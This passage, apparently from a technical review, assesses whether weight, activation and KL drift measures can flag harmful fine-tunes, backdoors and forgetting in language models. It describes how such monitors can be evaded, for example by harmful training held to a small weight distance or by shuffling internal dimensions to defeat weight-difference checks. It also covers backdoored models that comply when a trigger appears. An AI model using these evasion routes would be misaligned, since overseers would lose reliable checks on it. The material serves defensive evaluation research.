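Researchers usually approximate the Fisher matrix, F. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) uses the empirical Fisher, which replaces sampled responses with the answers in a dataset, because the true Fisher requires several backward passes through the network. Guo and colleagues also used the empirical version. Another common approximation keeps only the diagonal of F, which ignores interactions between weights. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their sum, and each has a Fisher value of 100. Raising one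 by 0.07 and lowering the other by 0.07 leaves the output unchanged, but the diagonal formula gives 0.49 nats.

### When the weights move and the outputs do not

Something similar happens on a larger scale in the attention layers. Each attention head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to turn token activations into queries and keys, and the dot product of a query and a key determines how strongly one token influences another. Multiplying the query matrix by 2 and the key matrix by ½ leaves every dot product unchanged, and therefore the model's output too.

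If both matrices have a norm of 10, doubling one and halving the other moves the weights by √(10² + 5²) = 11.2, or 79% of the pair's original norm. With larger factors, the distance has no upper limit. A Fisher-weighted distance does not fix this, because the approximation behind it holds only for small changes.

Kim rescaled matrices in this way in a range of trained models. The classifiers' predictions did not change. The language models' predictions also stayed the same, except at one layer of GPT-2-large, where rounding errors changed 0.05% of next-token predictions. The rescaling also works in models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order.

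Other changes to the weights also leave the output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that in standard attention any invertible matrix can replace the factor 2, as long as the key matrix undergoes the matching inverse change. The same is true of the value and output matrices, and a developer can also reorder the heads. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that when several heads share one key matrix, they must all undergo the same change.

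Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely by itself to rescale or rotate the weights much without altering what the model computes, but other processing can. Kim notes that several compression methods do this as a first step. If only one of the two models has been through this step, the distance between them may be enormous for a harmless reason. A large weight distance with almost no KL divergence on varied prompts suggests this has happened. To check, an evaluator can compare the product of the query and key matrices, which the rescaling leaves unchanged.

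### Harmful change at a constant distance

The more worrying possibility is that a model becomes dangerous while its weights hardly change. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Anchor* with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on harmful examples while penalising its L2 distance from the safe original. They then measured how often a moderation model classed its responses to unseen malicious requests as harmful.

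Between an early checkpoint and a late one, this score rose from 8 to 73, while the weight distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88. The same model, when trained without a penalty to classify the sentiment of film reviews, had a distance above 2. Any threshold high enough to pass the harmless sentiment classifier would also have passed the harmful model.

The weights could keep moving while their distance from the original stays the same, because two checkpoints that are each about 0.9 from the original can be up to 1.8 apart.

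A parallel test penalised drift in activations at every layer. The harmful score rose from 12 to 59, while the average drift stayed at about 35, below the harmless model's.

The results show that harmful training can move a model less than harmless training, but not that it normally does. Only the harmful models were trained with a distance penalty, which may account for most of the gap. Lu and colleagues also trained with LoRA but describe the measure only as the distance between parameters, so it is unclear whether they measured it on the matrices B and A or on their product.

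Some published defences against harmful fine-tuning keep the weights or activations close to those of the safe model. When a developer has used one of these, a small distance mainly shows that the penalty for moving away from that model worked.

In work on their own defence, Lu and colleagues penalised changes to activations on a few harmful requests, at one layer at a time. With the penalty at the last layer, training on partly harmful data gave a harmful score of 5.8. With it at any of the earlier layers they tried, the score stayed above 50, because later layers could compensate for the constraint. Low activation drift in the middle of a model is therefore weak evidence that its answers are unchanged, even on the prompts tested.

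### Keeping the direction

A norm does not record the direction of the update, which is what distinguishes the cases above. Results from Lu and colleagues give reason to doubt that checking each update against a list of dangerous directions would work. They confined harmful training to eight random, very restricted sets of updates. Harmful behaviour returned every time, with scores above 65, although the eight updates were almost at right angles to one another.

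Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the directions from the update itself. The method has three steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the reference weights from the fine-tuned weights for the two matrices that write to the model's main stream of activations, and compute the singular value decomposition of each difference.
2. Keep the output directions with the 20 largest singular values from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
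3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. Flag any later input that falls outside a range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method mainly on models with a backdoor, which comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears in the prompt. The method flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered conversations in eight of nine set-ups, and 67% in the ninth. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations in all nine. They suspect the 67% result was low because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method still flagged only 70% when they repeated the test with rarer trigger words.

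Results varied more for three models whose developers had tried to remove certain knowledge. The method flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of conversations about the removed subjects, with false positive rates of up to 1.8%.

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared their method directly with a measure of size. For five backdoored models, they flagged inputs on which the activation shift between the two models was unusually large.

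| Backdoored model | Flagged by weight directions | Flagged by length of activation shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% |

Both methods had false positive rates of about 2% or less on ordinary conversations. But the length of the shift flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests without the trigger, which the models correctly refused. Safety training and the backdoor had both changed the activations, and length alone could not distinguish the two changes.

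Subtracting the reference weights matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection rates on the same five models ranged from 7% to 100%, with false positive rates of around 10%.

These figures are for detecting inputs, not for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Before release, an evaluator can look at the conversations that score highest and lowest along each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three widely used models with a million conversations, and had a language model describe what the extreme cases had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in half of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

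This is close to what a backstop should do, since few panels would include emoji use as a trait. However, the method again depends on prompts, so it can't reveal a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger.

Someone could also evade this method by shuffling the order of the fine-tuned model's internal dimensions, so that subtracting the reference weights no longer gives a meaningful difference. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the norm of the weight difference would reveal the shuffling, which is a good reason to report the norm even when the analysis relies mostly on the difference's direction.

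*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a newer method that uses the direction of the weight change and doesn't require running any conversations. A script scores parts of the change against every token in the vocabulary and lists the tokens the change promotes most. A language model then reads this page. In one example, the page showed that the input "test" now promoted "invalid", from which a reader could work out that the fine-tuned model would change the ending of certain internet host names. The page includes no norms. Most of its other entries are punctuation and code tokens that harmless fine-tunes also change, so the script needs a set of reference updates for comparison.

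## How well drift size predicts lost abilities and changed answers

Most of the evidence on what drift size can predict is about forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Forgetting is easier to study than character because the tests have right answers and researchers can run the same tests before and after fine-tuning.

### Forgetting in a small network

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model wrote itself. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B dozens of times, with different settings, on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use, and then ran six standard tests of unrelated abilities. Both methods reached similar scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning caused almost no loss on the other tests, while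 supervised fine-tuning caused more, especially after training on maths.

The researchers switched to a three-layer image classifier because finding out what determined the loss of ability took far more runs than is practical with a language model. They first trained the classifier to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. It answered the even-or-odd question by naming a digit, and any digit that was correctly even or odd counted as right. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

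The digit task suits this purpose because it has many perfect solutions at different distances from the original network. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 and the odd digits 0.2 in total. A network that always answers "0" for this picture is always right and has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.16) = 1.83 nats. A network that gives each even digit 0.2 is also always right, but its reverse KL is ln(0.2/0.16) = 0.22 nats.

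Shenfeld and colleagues used five training methods, with about 500 runs of each (counting checkpoints saved partway), and fitted a quadratic curve relating forgetting to each measure of drift. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Measure of drift | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
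| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight distance, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight distance, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight distance, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation shift, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation shift, L1 | 0.52 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The L1 measures add up absolute values instead of squares. The two directions of KL predict about equally well here, and both predict much better than every weight and activation measure. Fisher-weighted distance predicted no better than the spectral norm, even though the researchers calculated the Fisher matrix on images from the old task, which should have been an advantage.

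Two further experiments suggest that KL, or something closely tied to it, affects forgetting rather than just correlating with it. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which digit labels would give perfect accuracy at the lowest possible KL, and networks trained on those labels forgot even less than networks trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself, so the training method mattered less than the answers the network ended up giving.

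In the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, a plausible explanation that they did not test. The figures in the table all come from the small network, so they don't establish how much better KL would do than the other measures in a language model.

In one language-model experiment, an internal measure separated models trained with reinforcement learning from models trained with supervised fine-tuning, though they had reached similar accuracy on the new task. The researchers ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the models and compared their internal representations with the original model's, using a variant of CKA based only on each paragraph's nearest neighbours. The similarity score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The experiment compared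 two methods and didn't test prediction, but it used text unrelated to the training, as a backstop would.

### KL on the new task, not on broad prompts

The KL in these results was measured on the new task. In the small network, for example, Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on pictures of digits and forgetting on pictures of clothes. Using the new task is convenient because it doesn't require prompts for everything the model could do before fine-tuning, which nobody can fully list.

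KL on the new task differs from the KL an evaluator would measure on a broad set of prompts. It includes the change the developer wanted, so a high value may only mean that the model had a lot to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues did not report how well KL on broad prompts predicts forgetting. It might predict forgetting better, since it is closer to the abilities at risk, or it might miss the loss of an ability that its prompts don't test.

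It is also not obvious why KL on digits should predict how much worse the network gets at clothes, since the pictures are so different. Part of the reason may be that both tasks share the same weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that individual training steps that produced more KL on the digits also tended to push the weights in a direction that made the network worse at clothes. They say they can't fully explain this and don't know whether the relation holds in the largest models.

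### Weaker results elsewhere

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but KL predicted the amount of forgetting much less accurately. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. Some models learned from their own correct answers, some from a larger model's answers, and some by reinforcement learning. They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on tasks other than the one being trained, including two safety datasets.

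The table gives forward KL, estimated from 100 examples, followed by the percentage points lost.

| Model and new task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, puzzles | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
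| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, puzzles | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. The curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language models had an R² of 0.71. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the KL values, is about 0.54, so the few enormous values do not explain the weaker fit.

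Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the smallest loss in every row, but between the two supervised methods, the model with the higher KL lost less in four of the six rows. KL predicted loss even less well across rows. The Llama model that learned puzzles by reinforcement learning had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing, while the Qwen model that learned general knowledge from its own answers had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points. Any KL threshold between 3.0 and 70.6 would have flagged the Llama model and missed the Qwen model.

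In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) used six training methods to teach models new facts from synthetic news stories or biomedical texts. They compared the KL per token on the training documents with the loss in instruction following and in maths, and found correlations that changed sign.

| Model and documents | Instruction following | Maths |
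|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is calculated from only six models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. With a sample that small, the usual 95% interval around +0.54 runs from about −0.48 to +0.94, so none of the eight correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. The negative ones are still informative, because the interval around −0.55 reaches only about +0.47, well below the 0.84 that corresponds to an R² of 0.71.

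### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is the mix of training methods. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ a lot in KL and in forgetting, so including both in a comparison is enough to produce a good correlation, even if KL predicts little within either method. The table from Chen and colleagues looks much like this. Padmanabhan and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so no such gap could strengthen their correlations. The mix of methods can't be the only reason, since in the small network two different sets of supervised labels fell on the same curve.

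Pooling different tasks also weakens the relation. KL values near 1,000 look like totals over whole responses, so they would also depend on answer length. Shenfeld and colleagues' small-network experiment avoids this problem because it has one new task and one old task.

There may also have been too little forgetting to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning on the biomedical texts did not change the Llama model's instruction-following score of 85.25%, while fine-tuning on the news stories cut it to 68.11%. Three of the four correlations for the biomedical texts are negative, while all four correlations for the news stories are positive. When most models lose little, noise in the tests can easily make a correlation positive or negative.

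Even if drift size reliably predicted average forgetting, it would not show which abilities a model had lost. After fine-tuning on the news stories, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 49.9% to 24.5% in maths but only from 53.7% to 52.3% on hard reasoning tasks. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models mostly lost what they had gained in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Across seven tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth, Qwen3-8B.

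That fourth model had become worse at the reasoning tasks during post-training, and fine-tuning it on news stories then raised its score from 47.4% to 53.9%. Drift back towards the raw model can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

Evaluators can most safely use KL as a warning of forgetting when they compare fine-tunes that share a starting model, a task and a response length. The evidence gives little support for a single KL limit for every fine-tune.

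### Answers that change while accuracy holds

Research on compression gives a clearer example of a generic measure catching what fixed tests missed. Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs, for instance by storing each weight in fewer bits, and developers usually check it by comparing accuracy before and after. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared individual answers instead. Six compression schemes changed accuracy on seven tests by no more than about 2 percentage points, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

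Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so those answers change more often. This offsets the lower chance that a changed wrong answer becomes right, since only one of the three other options in a four-option question is correct. For Llama 2 70B on a general-knowledge test, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compressing this model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

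For example, a model might get 600 of 1,000 questions right before compression. Compression then turns 30 right answers wrong and replaces 53 wrong answers with different ones. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains about 18 right answers, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points even though 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, slightly more than a third tend to become right, so accuracy falls even less.

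On the general-knowledge test, KL and the share of answers that flipped had a rank correlation of 0.98. Flips also seemed to matter in open-ended conversations, which GPT-4 marked out of ten. Most compressed versions of the larger models scored lower than the originals, with Llama 2 70B falling from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23. Some smaller models scored slightly higher after compression, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the marking. They describe flips as only a warning, since a changed answer may do no harm in a given application.

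The KL and the accuracy were computed on the same questions, so accuracy missed the change because averaging hid it, not because the topic was untested. An evaluator with a trait panel can look for hidden changes without running more prompts by counting the prompts whose verdict changed after fine-tuning, as well as comparing the average scores.

### From KL to changed tokens

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how many changed choices a given KL implies. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. Each copy read the same text as its original, and a flip here means that the most likely next token changed. For a given model and type of text, the share of flipped tokens followed a power law,

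flip rate ≈ κ · KL^α, with α close to ½,

where KL is the average per token and κ is a constant for that model and text.

If compression moves every token's score by a small amount ε, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to ε, and so does the number of changed tokens. KL grows with ε², as it does for small weight updates. The number of changed tokens therefore grows with the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter only halves it. This relation held well from 0.001 to 0.25 nats per token, but above that it increasingly underestimated the number of changed tokens.

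The exponent varied slightly by type of text, averaging 0.53 on school maths problems, 0.51 on general-knowledge questions and 0.48 on ordinary encyclopedia text. The constant κ varied far more, from 0.13 to 0.57 across all combinations of model and text. A KL of 0.01 nats per token could therefore correspond to anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens having changed.

Most of this variation comes from averaging the KL before taking the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01 nats, while in another text 4% of tokens have 0.25 nats and the rest have none. Both average 0.01. Averaging the square roots of each token's KL instead gives 0.1 for the even text and 0.02 for the uneven one, so the uneven text has far fewer flips. Maths solutions are uneven because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the change.

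Total variation avoids the problem because it grows with ε rather than ε². The ratio of flips to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. Felicio also compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% to see how often the copy with more flips had the lower drift figure. On the same model and text, this happened in 0.2% of pairs for KL. When models and texts could differ, it happened in 10.8% of pairs for KL and 1.3% for total variation. An evaluator comparing drift figures from different reports would do better with total variation.

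Neither figure shows whether the changes do damage. Felicio pruned Gemma 3 4B (set some of its weights to zero) using two methods. At the same KL of 0.10 nats on maths problems, and with nearly the same share of flips, accuracy fell by 33.3 percentage points with one method and rose by 4.8 with the other.

These rules may not hold for fine-tuning, which Felicio did not test. They depend on the scores being disturbed much as random noise would disturb them, which is roughly what compression does, but fine-tuning pushes the scores in a chosen direction. Total variation also predicted forgetting less well than KL in Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, so the best measure for counting changed tokens may not be the best for estimating lost abilities.

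### What carries over to character

Drift size probably predicts changes in a model's character less well than it predicts forgetting. Almost any large disturbance will make a model worse at maths, because there are many ways to get a sum wrong. But a model starts flattering users or praising dictators only after a consistent push in one direction, and drift size does not measure direction.

Ability tests don't reliably detect misaligned answers either. The fish-recipe model of Dubiński and colleagues, for example, gave misaligned answers but kept its accuracy on a test of truthfulness.

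The results on forgetting are more relevant to traits that a model can lose, such as refusing dangerous requests. Refusal comes largely from post-training, as do instruction following and maths, which suffered most in Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, so it may be similarly fragile. Chen and colleagues included safety datasets in their measure of forgetting, but they compared KL only with the average over all the tests, so their results don't show how well KL tracked safety alone.

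Forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better than reverse KL (0.96 versus 0.93), as expected, since it is better at detecting behaviour that a model has lost. That small difference is a poor reason to drop reverse KL from a check on character, because reverse KL is better at detecting harmful behaviour that the model almost never showed before fine-tuning.

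## How well drift size predicts a change of character

Nghiem and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether drift size can distinguish dangerous fine-tunes from safe ones. They compared their monitor, which tracks seven trait directions, with several measures not tied to specific traits, using the same models and the same definition of danger.

### How the test worked

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA on seven datasets. They ran each combination three times, with 1,000 examples per run, and saved 13 checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) from each run.

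The researchers used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture with a few harmful requests that the answers comply with. They held out the other three for testing: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation on medical, legal and security questions, and number sequences with sinister associations. This gave 624 checkpoints for calibration and 468 for testing.

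Each checkpoint answered 72 open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues once. GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and those below 30 counted as misaligned. Refusals, stray code and incoherent answers were excluded. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned, which means at least five if all 72 answers count. Of the 468 held-out checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

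The researchers tested how well each measure predicted the misalignment rate. For each of the four models, they fitted a regression on the calibration checkpoints to predict the rate from the measure, then applied it unchanged to the held-out checkpoints. The alarm went off if the predicted rate was above 6%.

The activation measure was the length of the average shift in activations over 115 neutral prompts, taken at one layer and at each prompt's last token. The trait monitor used the same activations but measured how far they moved along directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, the researchers gave the reference model system prompts that called for the trait or its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt.

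Even the generic measures therefore relied on labelled examples of misalignment. An evaluator without such examples would have to guess the threshold and would probably do worse. The comparison also left out KL divergence, which predicted forgetting best in Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, so we don't know how well it would do on this test.

### Misses and false alarms

The table gives the results on the held-out checkpoints, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column is the area under the ROC curve.

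| Measure | False negative rate | False positive rate | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% (0.4–3.6) | 2.0% (0.4–4.4) | 0.989 |
| Length of activation shift | 24.0% (12.2–38.9) | 2.0% (0.4–4.6) | 0.959 |
| LoRA norm, one value per layer | 17.1% (6.8–30.7) | 10.8% (1.7–20.8) | 0.937 |
| LoRA norm, total | 50.2% (35.1–65.6) | 16.7% (3.3–33.3) | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0% (31.7–65.8) | 15.9% (12.1–20.1) | 0.763 |

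The total LoRA norm did badly, missing half of the dangerous checkpoints and flagging one in six of the safe ones. Training loss, which developers log anyway, was about as bad. Using a separate LoRA norm for each layer cut the miss rate to 17%, so it matters where in the model the weights changed.

The activation shift ranked checkpoints better than its miss rate suggests. Its area under the curve means it ranked a dangerous checkpoint above a safe one about 96% of the time. More than half of its misses (27 of 52) came from the Llama model trained on subtle misinformation, where it missed nine of the 13 checkpoints in each run. Many of the misses therefore seem to come from the threshold set for that model using the calibration data.

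The trait monitor's advantage depends partly on the type of regression. The figures in the table come from a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Gradient boosting, a related method, gave 2.3% misses but 11.6% false alarms. A simple linear regression gave 16.6% misses and 21.1% false alarms, no better than the per-layer LoRA norm. The calibration data gave little reason to prefer the random forest to gradient boosting. However, the table favors the generic measures in one respect, because the regression shown for each was chosen after the fact as the one that missed the fewest held-out checkpoints.

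The choice of traits seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the seven directions with seven for style, such as verbosity, formality and humour, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions, it missed 43.9%. Both results are worse than using only the length of the activation shift, so the benefit of the original seven directions did not come from having seven numbers instead of one.

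One reason to be careful about applying these rates to a backstop is that the test defines danger by the answers to a fixed set of 72 questions, the same kind of check that a backstop is supposed to supplement. A checkpoint that had become much more sycophantic but gave acceptable answers to those questions would count as safe, and an alarm on it would count as false. The results therefore show how well drift can stand in for a misalignment panel, but not how well it finds changes that a panel leaves out.

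Second, the 251 safe checkpoints were easy cases. Of these, 156 came from the number-sequence runs, which failed to cause misalignment and barely moved the models. The other 95 came from the early stages of runs that later became dangerous. None came from harmless training that had moved a model a long way, so the activation shift's false positive rate could be much higher than 2.0% in ordinary fine-tuning.

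### Harmless training with large drift

Nghiem and colleagues' matched benign control on extreme sports is a more direct test of harmless drift. The dangerous dataset contains first-person stories that endorse recklessness. For the benign version, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts. The researchers trained each model three times on each version.

The table gives the drift at the end of training, measured along the seven trait directions and divided by the length of the reference model's mean activation.

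| Model | Drift, dangerous data | Drift, harmless data | Misaligned answers, dangerous data | Misaligned answers, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.57 | 0.41 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 0.46% |
| Gemma | 0.39 | 0.12 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.08 | 26.4% | 0% |

Training on harmless data caused 72% as much drift as training on dangerous data for Llama and 65% as much for Qwen, but only about a third as much for the other two models. Llama drifted further on harmless data than the other three models did on dangerous data, so no single limit could work for all four. The amount of drift also didn't indicate how misaligned a model had become, since Mistral drifted least on the dangerous data but gave the most misaligned answers.

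Within each model, however, the dangerous version always drifted further than the safe one. A limit of 0.5 for Llama and 0.2 for each of the others would have separated all the final checkpoints correctly, but nobody could have chosen those limits without first training both versions or very similar ones. The trait monitor, which was built without the sports data, missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints overall and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, but it missed four of the eight dangerous Qwen checkpoints.

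A drift limit set for a single model can fail too. The researchers found that one combination of the seven traits, mostly lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift between runs. Two Llama runs had each moved about 0.49 along this axis. The one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and counted as safe, while the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. The runs had moved by different amounts on individual traits, which the single number could not show.

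Long training runs can also cause false alarms. The researchers fine-tuned the four models on 5,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca for 626 steps, and all of them stayed below 6% misalignment throughout. An alarm based only on drift along the main axis still flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, because harmless drift builds up over time.

Adding the number of training steps and the drift per step to the alarm removed the false positives for three models and left 2.8% for Gemma. The alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. This is encouraging, but calibration required another long harmless run, and the results were sensitive to the alarm's threshold, which was a 50% estimated probability of danger. A 40% threshold would have flagged a quarter of the harmless Qwen checkpoints, and a 60% threshold would have missed a quarter of the dangerous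 Llama ones.

Alarms also got worse when the training method changed. In full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, drift levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. When alarms calibrated on LoRA runs were applied to full fine-tuning, those using the trait directions and a random forest missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, and those using the main axis alone missed 35%.

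The most serious failure came when the researchers started from a model that was already misaligned. The trait monitor, calibrated on a sound model, missed every dangerous checkpoint. Drift measures in general probably have the same limitation, because a small distance from the reference model is reassuring only if the reference model was sound.

Domingues and colleagues provide wider evidence that harmless training usually leaves character unchanged. They trained 104 control models on harmless answers to the same prompts as their misaligned models. The controls' scores across the eight behaviours fell by an average of 0.023, and only one control's score rose by more than 0.090. This control, a Ministral model fine-tuned on secure code, rose by 0.275, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that training on code may itself have had an effect. A large drift number after harmless training is therefore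 usually a false alarm, but an evaluator still has to check the control's behaviour.

### Uncertainty and weight updates

Two smaller studies with harmless controls found a similar overlap in other quantities. *What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?* measured models' uncertainty about the next token. Emergently misaligned models were significantly more uncertain than the original models, but a control trained on harmless examples was about as uncertain as the misaligned ones. The study concludes that uncertainty has more to do with the change of subject matter than with alignment.

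The order of the uncertain tokens did differ. The correlation between one token's entropy and the next's, called lag-1 autocorrelation, was stronger in the misaligned models. Suppose a response has eight tokens, four with an entropy of 0 and four with an entropy of 1. The average is 0.5 in any order, but the autocorrelation is 0.63 if the four uncertain tokens all come at the end and −0.88 if certain and uncertain tokens alternate. The study interprets the misaligned pattern as uncertainty about whether to behave well or badly, rather than about wording. That is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it.

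In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a dangerous weight update with a harmless one made from almost the same data. For the dangerous update, they rewrote harmless instructions so that the model tended to refuse them, then trained it on these instructions paired with the original harmless answers. This training teaches the model to answer where it would have refused, and also makes it more willing to comply with harmful requests. For the harmless update, they paired the same answers with the original instructions.

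After 25 training steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the two updates to the value matrices (part of the attention layers) had a cosine similarity of 0.62. Both were much less similar to the updates from two openly harmful datasets.

| | Harmless control | First harmful dataset | Second harmful dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten instructions, all entries | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Rewritten instructions, selected 5% | −0.06 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

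Even comparing the direction of the whole updates would therefore have grouped this model with its harmless control. The second row covers only the 5% of entries where the two updates differed most, and there the similarity to the control disappears. Some of that drop is inevitable, because choosing the entries with the largest differences favours those where the updates have opposite signs.

A fairer comparison is with the control. The rewritten instructions moved the selected entries only slightly closer to the harmful updates than the control did (0.23 against 0.20 for one harmful dataset and 0.13 against 0.04 for the other), and each condition had a single training run. The result supports the idea that a small part of an update can account for the difference in safety, but it offers no practical way to find that part without a matched control.

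### When dangerous checkpoints are rare

Dangerous checkpoints made up 46% of the held-out set in the study by Nghiem and colleagues. That is a sensible mix for comparing measures, but far more than most developers should expect from ordinary fine-tuning. The share matters because it determines how often an alarm is right. If p is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, then

share of alarms that are right = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR],

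where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

Suppose that 2% of checkpoints are dangerous, or 200 in every 10,000. The 2% is only an illustration, because the true share is unknown and will vary between developers. With the error rates from the held-out test, the alarms would perform as follows.

| Alarm based on | Dangerous checkpoints caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
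|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| Length of activation shift | 152 | 196 | 44% |
| LoRA norm per layer | 166 | 1,058 | 14% |
| Training loss | 106 | 1,558 | 6% |
| Total LoRA norm | 100 | 1,637 | 6% |

In the held-out test, 97% of the alarms from the activation shift were correct, compared with 72% of those from the total LoRA norm. If dangerous checkpoints were rarer than in the test, an evaluator using the activation shift would investigate about two alarms for each dangerous checkpoint found. An evaluator using the total LoRA norm would investigate about 17 and still miss half of the dangerous checkpoints.

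When dangerous checkpoints are rare, the false positive rate matters most. For the activation shift, the 95% interval on that rate runs from 0.4% to 4.6%. The share of alarms that are correct is 80% at the low end of that interval and 25% at the high end. If an alarm flagged 69% of safe checkpoints, as the main-axis alarm did on the long Alpaca runs, only 3% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every dangerous checkpoint.

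If the activation shift raises no alarm, the chance that a checkpoint is dangerous falls from 2% to 0.5%. If the total LoRA norm raises no alarm, the chance falls only to 1.2%. Neither figure is low enough to justify skipping the trait panel, and both depend on future fine-tunes resembling the ones in the test.

### Limiting drift during training

A developer can penalise drift while the model trains. This has worked better than measuring drift afterwards as a warning, at least when the penalty uses KL divergence.

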